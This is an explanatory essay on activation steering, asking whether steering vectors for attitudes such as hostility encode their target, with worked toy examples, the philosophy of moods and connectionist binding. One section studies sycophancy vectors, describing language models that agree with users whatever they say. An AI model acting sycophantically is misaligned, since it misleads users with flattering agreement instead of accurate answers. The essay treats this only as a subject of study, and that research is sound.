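# Do Steered Value Concepts in Language Models Encode Their Target?

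## Activation steering and attitudes that have a target

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining it. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, its activations, and computes the next piece of text from them. To steer the model, a researcher adds a fixed list of numbers, a vector, to the activations while the model runs. Researchers usually label each vector with the trait it brings out in the text, such as hostility, love or honesty.

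Hostility is an attitude that someone has, usually towards someone else. A vector labeled "hostile" might encode who is hostile and to whom, or it might encode only hostility, while the surrounding text determines who is hostile to whom. Few studies have tested this directly. The distinction matters a lot for vectors meant to make models kinder or more altruistic, because being kind to a user who hopes to defraud someone is different from being kind to the intended victim.

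*From Weights to Activations* (2026) breaks steering into three steps: pick a concept, compute a vector for it, and add the vector at chosen layers of the model. In 2023, Turner and colleagues published an early method, Activation Addition, which computes the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", by subtracting the activations for one from the activations for the other. In 2024, Rimsky and colleagues averaged such differences over many pairs of examples, which gives more robust vectors. The word "Love" on its own doesn't specify who loves or who is loved, so an Activation Addition vector could come from text that has no target.

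### How steering works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, in a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds one vector for each token position, called the residual stream at that position. In a large model, this vector contains thousands of numbers. *VIAS* (2026), a paper on steering a model towards several values at once, describes the stream as a running representation that each layer reads from and writes to. The model computes its next token from the stream's final state, so editing the stream changes the output.

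Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between positions. At each position, the layer computes a key, used for matching, and a value, which holds content to pass on. At a later position, it compares that position's query with the earlier keys and takes in a blend of the values, weighted towards the best matches. If a story introduces Ben in its first line, attention carries information about Ben to the position where the model produces the word "him" a page later. The model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache instead of recomputing them for each new token. Layers after an edit compute their keys and values from the altered stream, so an edit at one position can affect text much further on.

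An activation direction is a vector in this space of activations that goes with a concept. The usual way to find one is the difference of means. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) starts from N pairs of responses to shared prompts, where one response in each pair shows the trait and the other does not. Write aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ for the two activations of pair i at a chosen layer. The direction is then their average difference:

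v = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

Steering adds a multiple of this direction to the activation h that the model has just computed:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. A positive α pushes the model towards the trait and a negative α pushes it away.

Suppose activations had two numbers instead of thousands, and averaged (4, 2) on hostile responses and (1, 3) on friendly ones. The difference of means is v = (3, −1). If the activation on a neutral sentence is h = (2, 2), steering with α = 0.5 gives h′ = (2, 2) + (1.5, −0.5) = (3.5, 1.5), which is most of the way to the hostile average.

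The same direction can serve as a probe, a simple readout that tests whether information is present in activations. The researcher projects an activation onto the line along v and measures its signed distance from the midpoint between the hostile and friendly averages, here (2.5, 2.5). The hostile average scores +1.58 and the friendly average −1.58. The neutral sentence scores −0.32 before steering and +1.26 after it. Unlike probing, steering changes the activations and so tests how the direction affects the text.

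In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) built vectors for sentiment, toxicity, topic and readability, each from 100 pairs of texts that differed mainly in that property, and added them while models wrote summaries. For one small model summarizing news articles, the average sentiment score was −0.08 without steering, −0.55 at a strength of −2 and 0.79 at a strength of +2. Beyond that range the text degraded, as models first invented facts that suited the sentiment and then repeated words associated with it. The scores rate each summary as a whole, so they show that steering changed the sentiment but don't show whom or what the summary criticized.

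In the same paper, steering a larger model towards toxicity also made its summaries more negative, but steering it towards negative sentiment hardly changed their toxicity. Braun and colleagues explain this asymmetry by noting that negative content need not be toxic. Toxic text typically attacks somebody, while a gloomy summary need not, so the result is consistent with the idea that a model can separate negativity from aggression towards a person. This is an inference, since the experiment did not examine who was attacked.

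Methods also differ in where they add the vector. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) notes that Activation Addition adds it at one token position, while the averaged version adds it at every position during generation. In both cases the vector stays fixed. In the example above, steering adds (1.5, −0.5) whether the prompt concerns Ben, a landlord or the weather. If the vector contains a target, it therefore contains the same target every time, and a target that changes from prompt to prompt has to come from outside the vector. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that the effect of a fixed vector still depends on the activation it is added to and on what the later layers compute from the sum.

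### Holder, kind and target

The sentence "Anna is hostile to Ben" describes an attitude with three parts: a holder (Anna), a target (Ben), and a kind (hostility). The target can also be a group or a thing. In text that a language model produces, the holder can be a character in a story, the user, or the assistant that the model plays.

Researchers who train software to extract opinions from text already use a similar division. *Structured Sentiment Analysis as Dependency Graph Parsing* (2021) defines an opinion as a holder expressing a polarity towards a target through a particular expression. In the example of Anna and Ben, the expression is "is hostile to" and the polarity is negative. The kind of attitude is more specific than its polarity, since fear, contempt and hostility are all negative but lead to quite different behaviour.

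"Anna is hostile to Ben" and "Ben is hostile to Anna" contain the same two people and the same hostility, but they describe different situations. A system that represented only Anna, Ben and hostility, without marking who is hostile to whom, could not distinguish the two sentences. Researchers call this marking of roles "binding".

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, makes a similar point about AI systems in general. If a researcher finds that the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active inside a system, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a researcher who knew the whole proposition would not know whether the system had it as a goal, a belief about the world or a supposition to reason from. Chalmers therefore distinguishes work that finds concepts from work that finds attitudes to propositions. A hostility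 direction seems to represent a concept. It could be active because a character hates someone, because a user has asked what hostility is, or because the text condemns it.

### Emotions, moods and their objects

Philosophers have long argued about whether an affective state has to be about something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) traces the modern vocabulary to Anthony Kenny, who in 1963 distinguished an emotion's particular object from its formal object. If Anna fears a dog, the dog is the particular object of her fear, and the formal object is danger, the property she implicitly ascribes to the dog by fearing it. In 1987 Ronald de Sousa divided particular objects into targets, which are the specific entities an emotion is about, and facts or states of affairs. Love of Mary has Mary as its target, and perhaps no proposition captures what the lover loves about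 her. Anger that one's life has turned out badly has a fact as its object and may have no target.

So even emotions do not always have a target, though many do. Some states seem to lack an object of either sort. A person can be elated without being elated about anything, and many philosophers and psychologists call such states moods. Giustina, in *Moods and the Salience of Subjectivity*, gives the example of an irritable person, who gets angry at the cashier more easily but is not irritable *at* the cashier. The difference matters to the people nearby. Grzankowski and Textor, in *Moods*, observe that a colleague in an angry mood calls for some care, whereas a colleague who is angry with you is best avoided.

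A mood without a target still has a holder. Giustina argues that in a mood, the person who has it stands out, rather than anything in the surroundings. A finding about the holder is therefore not enough to draw a conclusion about the target, or vice versa.

Philosophers disagree about whether moods have an object and, if so, what it is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Goldie held that moods take the whole world as their object, and Carolyn Price that they have a generic object but "watch out" for particular ones. Eric Lormand denied that moods are about anything, a view Price sets out in *Affect without Object* before offering a different one. Grzankowski and Textor also deny it, and they argue mainly from cases of anger. Someone can be angry with Christopher, with everyone at the meeting, or with people in general. All three are emotions, with boiling blood and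 shouting, though the last has an extremely wide target. If a mood were just an emotion with a wide object, rage at humanity would be a mood, and it plainly is not. Hostility to everyone is therefore different from hostility with no target.

Grzankowski and Textor themselves propose that a mood is a disposition. They compare it to superglue, which sticks to almost anything but doesn't represent the things it sticks to. A person in an angry mood easily becomes angry at whatever comes along, such as coffee that is too bitter and then a shower that is too cold. These episodes of anger have objects, although the mood itself doesn't. Grzankowski and Textor draw on C. D. Broad, who wrote that a mood tends to crystallize into an emotion towards the first suitable object available. They also draw on Alexander Shand, who described a man in a bad temper who complains about dinner and, once someone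 shows him that the dinner is good, complains about something else. Grzankowski and Textor distinguish both cases from a sentiment, such as dislike of all things French, which responds only to one class of object.

Mendelovici (2013), in *Pure Intentionalism About Moods and Emotions*, offers a rival account that is easier to express in terms of vectors. On this account, fear of a dog represents the dog as having a special property, scariness, while an undirected mood represents the same property without attaching it to anything. Moods and emotions therefore share a component, which becomes part of an emotion when it binds to the representation of an object. Grzankowski and Textor doubt that this removes the object, since a mood that represents scariness on its own may have scariness as its object.

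The two accounts can both apply to a steered model. The vector could be an unattached representation of hostility, as in Mendelovici's account, and its effect on the later layers could be a readiness to produce hostility towards whatever the text contains. Both accounts are about human minds, and only their structure carries over to models.

Psychologists have some evidence that people give their moods a target after the fact. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* describes the "mood-as-information" view, on which people judge a thing partly by how they feel about it, and may mistake an existing mood for a reaction to the thing. In one reported experiment, finding a coin in a copying machine influenced how people rated their overall well-being. The coin had little to do with the rest of their lives, but being asked about their well-being led them to direct the mood at their lives as a whole.

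Shargel, in *Emotions Without Objects*, goes further and argues that even ordinary emotions may lack objects. Shargel counts an emotion as directed at a particular thing only if it influences thought and behaviour in ways specific to that thing. Shargel reads two psychological studies as showing that anger fails this test, because it affects judgments about anything that seems offensive. On Shargel's account, people then decide whom they are angry at and suppress the effects that do not fit. This is a minority position, and Shargel says the aim is only to shift the burden of proof. The strongest competing reading is that an emotion has a primary effect on its own object and a broader secondary effect on everything else of that type. A language model could show the same mixed pattern.

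Researchers also disagree about where emotions end and moods begin. Rust (2026), in *Emotions, Moods, and Affective States*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, lists duration and directedness as competing criteria. Directedness is the one that matters for steering. Researchers choose how many tokens to add a vector to, so the vector's duration doesn't show whether it has a target.

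### What a "hostile" vector could be

Calling a vector "hostile" describes a representation and its effects on text, without claiming that the model feels anything. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) make the same qualification about their emotion vectors in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. Chalmers points out that even a thermostat can have a goal in a thin sense, a temperature it works towards, without our having to decide whether it has a mind. "Hostile" can have an equally thin sense here.

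A researcher might add a hostility vector while a model writes a scene about Anna, Ben and a waiter at a restaurant. If the vector acts like an attitude aimed at someone, it includes some information about the target along with the hostility. The target could be a named individual, a role such as whoever the speaker is addressing, or a broad class such as people in general. The hostility would stay aimed at that target from one scene to the next, even where the story gave Anna no reason for it.

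Alternatively, the vector may act like a mood, containing only the kind of attitude while the context supplies its target. The hostility would then be directed at Ben in a scene where Ben has just insulted Anna, and at the waiter in a scene where the waiter has spilled the soup. If nobody else were in the scene, it might be directed at an object, such as the soup.

Shargel's criterion suggests telling these apart by keeping the vector fixed, changing who is present and what they have done, and checking whether the effect stays with one target or moves. This test is harder to apply to a vector with a very wide target. Hostility to people in general would also move from Ben to the waiter, so in a crowded restaurant it would look just like a mood. The difference would show only in scenes with something other than a person to be hostile to.

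## What it means for a direction to carry information about a target

The claim that a hostility direction "carries information about the target" could mean three things, and each needs different evidence. The *presence claim* is that some probe could recover the target from the model's activations as a whole. The *projection claim* is that the score along the hostility direction varies with the target, so a scene where Anna is hostile to Ben scores differently from one where she is hostile to the waiter. The *steering claim* is that adding the direction changes who receives the hostility, not just how much there is.

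Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first rises with hostility, and the second is +1 if Ben is the target and −1 if the waiter is. Hostile scenes give (3, 1) and (3, −1), and friendly scenes give (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the difference between the hostile and friendly means is (3, 0). The presence claim is true because the second number identifies the target. The projection claim is false because both hostile scenes have the same score along (3, 0). If later layers read the target from the second number, the steering claim is also false, because adding (3, 0) makes a scene more hostile without changing its target.

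Now suppose the scenes with Ben are more violent and give (4, 1), while the hostile scenes with the waiter give (2, −1). The difference of means is still (3, 0). The score along this direction now separates Ben's scenes from the waiter's, so the projection claim is true, but steering still doesn't change the target. This can also happen when the scenes are equally violent, if the direction overlaps with a record of the target that later layers never use. *Representation Without Control* (2026) warns that activations can contain readable information with no causal connection to the model's outputs.

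In real models, the direction that best detects a concept often differs from the one that best changes it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the two directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models and found that they differed in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The best steering directions lay closer to the difference of means. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports a similar gap for hallucination, in which a model invents an answer about something that doesn't exist. Neither study varied a target, but both show that evidence for the projection claim can't replace evidence for the steering claim.

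### The swap test

A swap test compares two inputs that contain the same words with the roles reversed, such as "Anna despises Ben" and "Ben despises Anna". To test the presence claim, a researcher trains a probe to identify the target and checks whether its prediction changes between the two sentences. To test the projection claim, the researcher scores each sentence along the existing hostility direction and checks whether the scores differ.

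A detector that only registers which words occur, by adding up a fixed weight for each word, always fails this test. "Anna despises Ben" and "Ben despises Anna" both total w(Anna) + w(despises) + w(Ben), whatever the weights are.

A language model starts from much the same position, because before the first layer it looks up a vector for each token in a table. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) point out in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* that this table supplies the same set of vectors for "the dog bit the child" and "the child bit the dog". The model has to use attention in later layers to determine who bit whom.

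On ordinary text, a probe that detects a word can easily be mistaken for one that detects a target. If most of the hostile examples that mention landlords are hostile to landlords, a probe that responds to the word "landlord" will seem to detect hostility towards them. It would give the same score to a text in which a tenant despises a landlord and one in which a landlord despises a tenant.

Swapping the names is not quite enough, because a detector could also rely on word order. In an active English sentence the target usually comes last, so a probe for the last name would pass the swap test above without representing roles at all. Adding passive sentences catches it:

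| Sentence | Target | Does "Ben" occur? | Is Ben the last name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna despises Ben | Ben | yes | yes |
| Ben despises Anna | Anna | yes | no |
| Ben is despised by Anna | Ben | yes | no |
| Anna is despised by Ben | Anna | yes | yes |

The word detector outputs "yes" every time and is correct about Ben in half the cases. The last-name detector is correct for both active sentences and wrong for both passive ones. Only a detector that combines the order of the names with the grammar is correct for all four.

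A probe may also memorize particular names. If Ben and the waiter are the only targets in its training examples, it could learn to recognize each of them as a target without learning anything that applies to anyone else. The remedy is to train the probe on one set of names and test it on another.

### Who did what to whom

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, ran a version of the swap test on four models: BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 and Persimmon. They started with 94 base sentences, such as "the lawyer saved the author", and altered each one in several ways. Some changes kept the roles but altered the syntax, as in "the author was saved by the lawyer", while others reversed the roles within the same syntax, as in "the author saved the lawyer". In all four models, the activations for the base sentence were more similar to those for the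 reversed sentence than to those for the passive one, so they did not mostly reflect who did what to whom. People who rated the same kinds of pairs judged the passive sentence to be more similar to the base sentence.

This result doesn't refute the presence claim, because similarity across a whole activation depends on how much roles matter compared with everything else, and a target could occupy a few numbers out of several thousand. Denning and colleagues therefore also trained linear classifiers to predict from two sentences' activations whether their roles matched or were opposite. They wrote 1,200 new sentences in 12 constructions, because with simple actives and passives a classifier could succeed by using noun order and the presence of the word "by". They tested each classifier on constructions it had not seen. Most accuracies were below 0.6, and guessing would give 0.5. The best layer,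 in GPT-2, had a somewhat higher average, but its accuracy ranged from 0.32 to 0.995 depending on which constructions they held out.

The low scores are weaker evidence that the information is absent than they seem, because the classifiers worked on the difference between two activations. Suppose a model stored +1 when the man is the giver, as in "the man gave the woman the milk", and −1 when the woman is. Two sentences with matching roles would then differ by 0, and two with opposite roles would differ by +2 or −2, depending on which came first. No single cut-off can separate 0 from both +2 and −2. A probe that identifies the giver from one sentence at a time would not have this problem.

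Attention did better, with the best head reaching an accuracy of 0.79. Each layer contains several attention heads, each with its own set of weights. In most constructions, the best head's weights from the verb were higher for the one who acted than for the one acted upon. Denning and colleagues tested the heads only in BERT, because their method needs a model that processes text in both directions. The result matters for steering because researchers usually add vectors to the residual stream. If a model determines roles mainly through its attention weights, a vector in the stream could encode no target while the attention heads still direct the resulting hostility at someone.

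The models in this study are old and small. BERT dates from 2018, and the largest of the four has 8 billion parameters. Denning and colleagues also left out models trained on human feedback, because they wanted to know what a model can learn from word prediction alone.

Newer tests are more favourable to the presence claim. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, built sentences such as "the actor will see the chef" from 77 occupations and five verbs, and trained linear probes on the activation at the final period. In Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B, the probes identified the subject, verb and object with high accuracy. Every sentence was active, so a probe that detected the first noun rather than the subject would have done equally well. A second experiment partly addresses this problem. The model had to complete the prompt "the actor will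 see the student. the student will be seen by the". Replacing an activation with the corresponding one from a prompt about a linguist could shift the model's answer from "actor" to "linguist". The model was therefore using the role from the active sentence to complete the passive one.

In *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) controlled for word order. They described small groups of people who help or follow one another, putting the sentences in random order and choosing at random between phrasings such as "helps" and "is helped by". They trained a probe to find a direction from one person's activation to another's that corresponds to the relation between them. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the match between the decoded and true relations peaked in the middle layers, at rank correlations of about 0.5 to 0.7 for most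 of the five kinds of relation tested. An untrained copy of the model scored close to zero. Scores fell substantially for names absent from the probe's training data but stayed well above the baseline, so the probe had learned partly about roles and partly about particular names. Adding two people to the group cut the score for relations such as helping and following by more than half.

Even very small models contain some of this information. Griffiths and Musolesi trained models with at most 57 million parameters outside their embeddings, froze their layers, and asked questions such as "Who took a walk?" The frozen models beat untrained ones by 12 to 19 points on a 100-point scale. Training the whole model on the task added another 8 to 21 points.

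The presence claim is therefore fairly safe for simple descriptions of who did what to whom. We can infer little from this about the projection claim for hostility, because the probes in these studies could use whichever directions worked best, while a hostility direction comes from a contrast between hostile and friendly text and may ignore roles completely. The relations studied were also acts, such as seeing and helping, rather than attitudes. Work on a direction for pain is more closely related, but it examines whose pain the direction represents, which concerns the holder of the pain rather than its target.

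### Two targets and a fair comparison

To test the steering claim, a researcher needs prompts with at least two possible targets. If Ben is the only other person in the scene, any increase in Anna's hostility will probably be directed at him, whatever the vector contains. If the waiter is also present, the researcher can measure hostility towards each of them before and after steering. Let g be the change in hostility towards Ben minus the change in hostility towards the waiter.

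A positive g in one scene is not enough to show that a vector encodes a target. If Ben has just insulted Anna, a vector with no target could raise hostility towards Ben by 4 points and towards the waiter by 1, which gives g = 3. The researcher therefore needs a matched scene in which the waiter delivers the insult. The same vector would give g = −3 there, because the waiter is now the offender. A vector that encoded Ben as its target would raise g in both scenes. The researcher also needs to add the vector at matching positions in the two scenes, because adding it only at chosen tokens, such as Ben's name, could supply a target that the vector itself lacks.

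Any sufficiently large change to the activations will disturb the text, and a disturbed text might treat Ben differently for reasons unrelated to what the direction encodes. The standard control is to steer with random directions of the same length. *STEERCHECK* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) examines how much this control can establish. It compares 320 random directions with a difference-of-means vector meant to stop a Qwen model from deferring to users who are wrong. It matches the directions by how much they change the model's predictions on unrelated prompts rather than by length, since equally long vectors can disturb a model by very different amounts. The real vector had a larger effect than every random one, but the random directions still produced 26.5% of its effect on average.

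Beating random directions is a weak test, because in a space of many dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given vector. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. For a random direction in d dimensions, its typical size is about 1/√d. For d = 5,000 that is 0.014, which is the spread that Luo and colleagues measured. The control therefore doesn't test whether a rather different direction would work almost as well. In their data such directions often did, and those with a cosine of about 0.3 to the real vector had 73% of its effect.

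Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, found a case where a random control alone would have been misleading. They used Function Vectors, which average the outputs of the attention heads that matter most for a task. In a Qwen model, the vector for turning verbs into the past tense had an effect of 0.544, on a scale where 1 is the effect of replacing the activations at every later layer with those from a correct prompt. A random direction of the same length scored only 0.175, but a vector for a different task scored 0.665. In a Llama model steered to translate English into Spanish, the vector for the other task had almost no effect, so the intended vector did seem specific in that case.

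The more informative test of a claim about targets therefore compares vectors for the same attitude towards different targets. A vector labeled "hostile to Ben" should raise hostility towards Ben more than an equally strong vector labeled "hostile to the waiter" does. If both have the same effect, the labels describe the examples the researcher chose rather than what the vectors contain.

### A vector that suppressed agreement in general

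Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, shows how a vector can look specific because nobody tested the cases where it should do nothing. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users whatever they say. Buchan used Llama-3-8B-Instruct's activations just before each answer to build a difference-of-means vector that points from agreement with the user to disagreement. Researchers usually check such a vector by confirming that steering with it makes the model agree less with the opinions users state. Buchan instead presented the model with users on both sides of each of 25 topics, in separate conversations. The topics included whether cats are better than dogs and whether the Earth is flat or round.

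Without steering, the model agreed with both sides on seven topics, nearly all of them matters of taste. Steering reduced its agreement on these by 88.9%, from a baseline of 93.2%. It also reduced agreement with correct statements about well-established facts, which a vector specific to sycophancy should not have done. The mean reduction was 14.3% from a baseline of 95.7%, or 20% in Buchan's comparison of whole categories. These figures are for a prompt that asked the model to talk like a friend. With a neutral prompt and half the steering strength, agreement with the correct statements fell from 100% to 70%. The usual test would not have shown this effect, because the model almost never agreed with the false statements even without steering, which left little agreement to reduce.

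Buchan then found that the activations for sycophantic agreement and those for factual agreement lay in largely different subspaces, so the model represented the two differently. The steering vector, however, overlapped with both subspaces almost equally. This resembles the first toy example above, in which the activations contain a distinction that the vector lacks.

The size of the effect still differed greatly between the two kinds of agreement. Random directions produced a difference of only 7.3 percentage points, compared with 74.6 for the real vector, so the difference wasn't a general result of disturbing the model. Buchan could not find the cause in the activations before the answer, and suggests it lies in how the model processes the two kinds of content after the edit. The same could happen with targets. If a hostility vector makes Anna much more hostile to Ben than to the waiter,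 that could be because the story makes Ben easier to be hostile to, even if the vector has no more to do with Ben than with the waiter.

Buchan studied one model in detail. In a second, Mistral-7B-Instruct, steering lowered sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%, too weak an effect for a useful test. Luo and colleagues ran a similar check on two other models, with 64 facts that a user got either right or wrong. Steering improved the scores for correcting mistaken users in all four combinations of model and measure. In three of the four, it also lowered the scores when the user was right, which looks more like opposing the user than correcting errors. Results were better in free writing, where human raters found that one of the models corrected mistaken users more often without clearly doing worse when the user was right.

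"Opposing the user" may or may not describe an attitude with a target. The vector could make the model disagree with the user in particular or with any statement at all. The user was the only person making claims in both studies, so the results can't distinguish these possibilities. A prompt in which the user and a colleague each make a claim would distinguish them.

### Remapped answer labels

Shih and colleagues also tested whether the effect of steering follows a change in what the answers mean. They kept the task the same and let the prompt assign the correct answer to either of two arbitrary labels. A vector that promotes the correct answer should push the model towards label 0 when label 0 is correct, and towards label 1 when the assignment is reversed. Let g₀ and g₁ be the changes that steering causes in the model's preference for label 0 over label 1 under the two assignments. Shih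 and colleagues split the effect into two parts:

S = (g₀ − g₁)/2 and T = (g₀ + g₁)/2

S measures the part of the steering effect that follows the meaning the prompt assigns, and T measures the part that stays with a particular label. If steering always adds 1 to the preference for the correct answer, then g₀ = 1 and g₁ = −1, so S = 1 and T = 0. If it always adds 1 to the preference for label 0, then S = 0 and T = 1.

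Without steering, the Qwen model followed the assigned mapping on 93.3% of pairs and the Llama model on 70.3%, so both could use the new labels. But the effect of steering did not follow the assigned mapping. A vector for "the correct answer" should make S positive, but S was −0.315 in Qwen and −0.250 in Llama. T was −1.094 in Qwen and 0.225 in Llama. The two Qwen averages mean that steering pushed that model towards label 1 under both assignments, whichever label was correct.

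The same arithmetic applies to the restaurant example. Here g₀ comes from the scene where Ben gives the insult, and g₁ comes from the one where the waiter does. The vector without a target had g₀ = 3 and g₁ = −3, so S = 3 and T = 0, which means its effect depends entirely on the situation. A vector that carried information about Ben would have a positive T. Real vectors could easily have nonzero values for both S and T.

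Even if T is positive, the vector might be tied only to a name, because the effects that Shih and colleagues found were partly tied to literal labels. For example, a vector built from text about hostility to Ben might just make the word "Ben" more likely near an insult. To check, a researcher could swap the names so that the waiter is called Ben, but keep each character's role the same. If the hostility moves to the waiter, the vector was tied to the name. If it stays with the original character, the vector may contain something about that person's role, such as being Anna's companion.

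These tests used Function Vectors on translation and word-form tasks, so difference-of-means vectors for attitudes may behave differently. The tests do show that a steering effect may not follow a new assignment even when the model can.

Shih and colleagues also describe an edit that did behave like a change of content. They trained a model to write down a running state as it worked through a list of moves, then altered the internal record of that state without changing the written text. When the original and altered states led to different answers, the model applied the next move to the altered state 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for control edits. Researchers could test a hostility vector in a similar way. If steering has made the waiter the target of Anna's hostility, and Anna later regrets her behaviour, the model should have her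 apologize to the waiter.

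## Binding in connectionist theory

In the 1980s, connectionists modelled thinking with networks of simple units that pass numbers to one another over weighted connections. Language models are much larger networks of the same general kind. The activity of many units at once is a vector, so connectionists had to explain binding, or how a vector could represent who has which attribute. Their several schemes lead to quite different conclusions about what a vector for hostility alone could be.

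### What a sum leaves out

The simplest way to represent several things in one vector is to add their vectors together. Let the attitudes be hostile = (1, 0) and friendly = (0, 1), and let the people be Ben = (1, 0) and Cara = (0, 1). If Anna is hostile to Ben and friendly to Cara, the sum is:

hostile + Ben + friendly + Cara = (1, 0) + (1, 0) + (0, 1) + (0, 1) = (2, 2)

If Anna is friendly to Ben and hostile to Cara, the sum contains the same four vectors and is again (2, 2). Giving hostility and Ben different numbers doesn't distinguish the two situations. Even if each of the four had its own dimension, both sums would be (1, 1, 1, 1). Addition gives the same result in any order, so a sum records which features are present but not how they pair up. The word detector in the swap test failed for the same reason.

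The problem isn't specific to attitudes. In *Holographic Reduced Representations*, Plate (1995) points out that adding "red circle" to "blue triangle" gives the same vector as adding "red triangle" to "blue circle". In *From Simple Associations to Systematic Reasoning*, Shastri and Ajjanagadde (1990) call such interference cross-talk. In their example, a network that represents "John gave Mary Book1" and "Susan bought Car7" at the same time may also represent a "ghost fact", that Susan gave John Car7.

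One way to bind an attitude to its target is to give every combination its own unit, with one for "hostile to Ben" and another for "hostile to Cara". For 50 attitudes and 1,000 people this takes 50,000 units, and specifying which of those people holds the attitude raises the number to 50 million. The units would also have nothing in common, so a network could not apply what it learned about hostility to Ben to hostility to Cara.

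### Tensor products

*Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) proposed multiplying the vectors that belong together, then adding the products. The tensor product of an attitude a and a person p, written a ⊗ p, is a matrix with aᵢpⱼ in row i and column j. In the example, hostile ⊗ Ben has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and friendly ⊗ Cara has the rows (0, 0) and (0, 1).

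Adding these two matrices gives the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). In the reverse situation, hostile ⊗ Cara plus friendly ⊗ Ben gives the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). The two situations now have different representations, because the top row holds hostility, the bottom row holds friendliness, and each person has a column.

Multiplying the matrix by Ben's vector gives Anna's attitude to Ben. The first matrix gives (1, 0), which is hostile, and the second gives (0, 1), which is friendly. Multiplying the first matrix from the left by the vector for hostile gives the person Anna is hostile to. The result is the top row, (1, 0), which is Ben. If Anna were hostile to both people, the result would be Ben + Cara.

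The recovery is exact here because the vectors for Ben and Cara are perpendicular. Suppose Cara's vector is instead (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with Ben's. If Anna is hostile to Ben and friendly to Cara, the matrix has the rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and multiplying it by Ben's vector gives (1, 0.6). The 0.6 comes from Anna's friendliness towards Cara. Smolensky shows how to remove this error by multiplying by a different vector, one whose dot product is 1 with Ben's vector and 0 with Cara's. In this example it is (1, −0.75), which recovers (1, 0).

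A correcting vector of this kind exists as long as no person's vector is a weighted sum of the others', which limits the number of people to the number of dimensions. Beyond that limit, errors grow gradually. Smolensky estimated how many random vectors of length N a network can bind before the expected interference is as large as the correct signal, and found that the number grows with the square root of N. For N = 5,000, the formula gives about 90 bindings. The estimate is cautious because it adds up the sizes of the errors, many of which cancel in practice.

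The main drawback of tensor products is their size. Binding an attitude represented by 100 numbers to a person represented by 100 numbers takes a matrix of 10,000 numbers, and Smolensky acknowledged that the number of units could become prohibitive. Some special cases need fewer units. Many earlier models set aside a separate block of units for each role and copied the filler's pattern into it. Smolensky showed that these representations are also tensor products, in which each role's vector has a single active unit.

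### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

Smolensky began this work in response to a broader attack on connectionism. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued that the mind cannot be a connectionist network at the level at which it represents the world. Their argument from systematicity goes roughly as follows:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
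2. A theory of the mind has to explain this, since it would be a strange coincidence if the two abilities merely happened to occur together in everyone.
3. The explanation is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement, and that mental processes respond to the arrangement.
4. The nodes of a connectionist network have no such parts. One node may have the label "John loves the girl" and another the label "the girl loves John", but only the labels share words. The nodes themselves are related only by how activity flows between them.
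5. The mind is therefore not a connectionist network at that level, although a network might be the hardware on which it runs.

Fodor and Pylyshyn support the claim that thought is systematic by comparing speaking a language with memorizing a phrase book. Someone who has memorized a phrase book could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. A native speaker who can say one can always say the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn expect animal thought to be systematic too, though they admit that this is an empirical bet.

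A connectionist could answer that every brain happens to contain both nodes. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that this only restates the fact to be explained, and that the theory needs a mechanism that produces the two abilities together.

Other connectionists rejected the claim that their networks lack structure. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, pointed to numerous attempts to build structured representations into neural networks, and concluded that structure could not be the main point of disagreement. Tensor products also partly supply the missing mechanism. A network can take the tensor product of any attitude's vector and any person's vector, so a network that can form hostile ⊗ Ben needs no extra mechanism to form hostile ⊗ Cara.

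Fodor and Pylyshyn had already conceded that a network could represent structure by implementing a system of symbols, but they thought the explanation would then come from the symbols. It is debatable whether tensor products are an implementation in this sense. In the systems that Fodor and Pylyshyn defend, the symbol for a whole thought literally contains the symbols for its parts. In general, a tensor product matrix doesn't contain the vector for "hostile" as a piece, so a network has to compute that vector from the matrix. Smolensky also hoped that networks would process all the parts of a structure in parallel instead of one symbol at a time. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists Smolensky's model among several proposed answers to the challenge and judges it generally unclear whether they succeeded.

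Language models have changed this debate because they are neural networks, and the experiments on who did what to whom show that they represent at least simple relations between people. It is still an open question whether they do this by implementing something like Fodor and Pylyshyn's symbols.

Fodor and Pylyshyn also argue that being able to think that John loves the girl helps with thinking that the girl loves John only if "loves" contributes roughly the same meaning to both thoughts. They call this compositionality. If it holds for hostility, all hostile thoughts share a component that doesn't change with the target, and a steering vector for hostility could in principle isolate that component.

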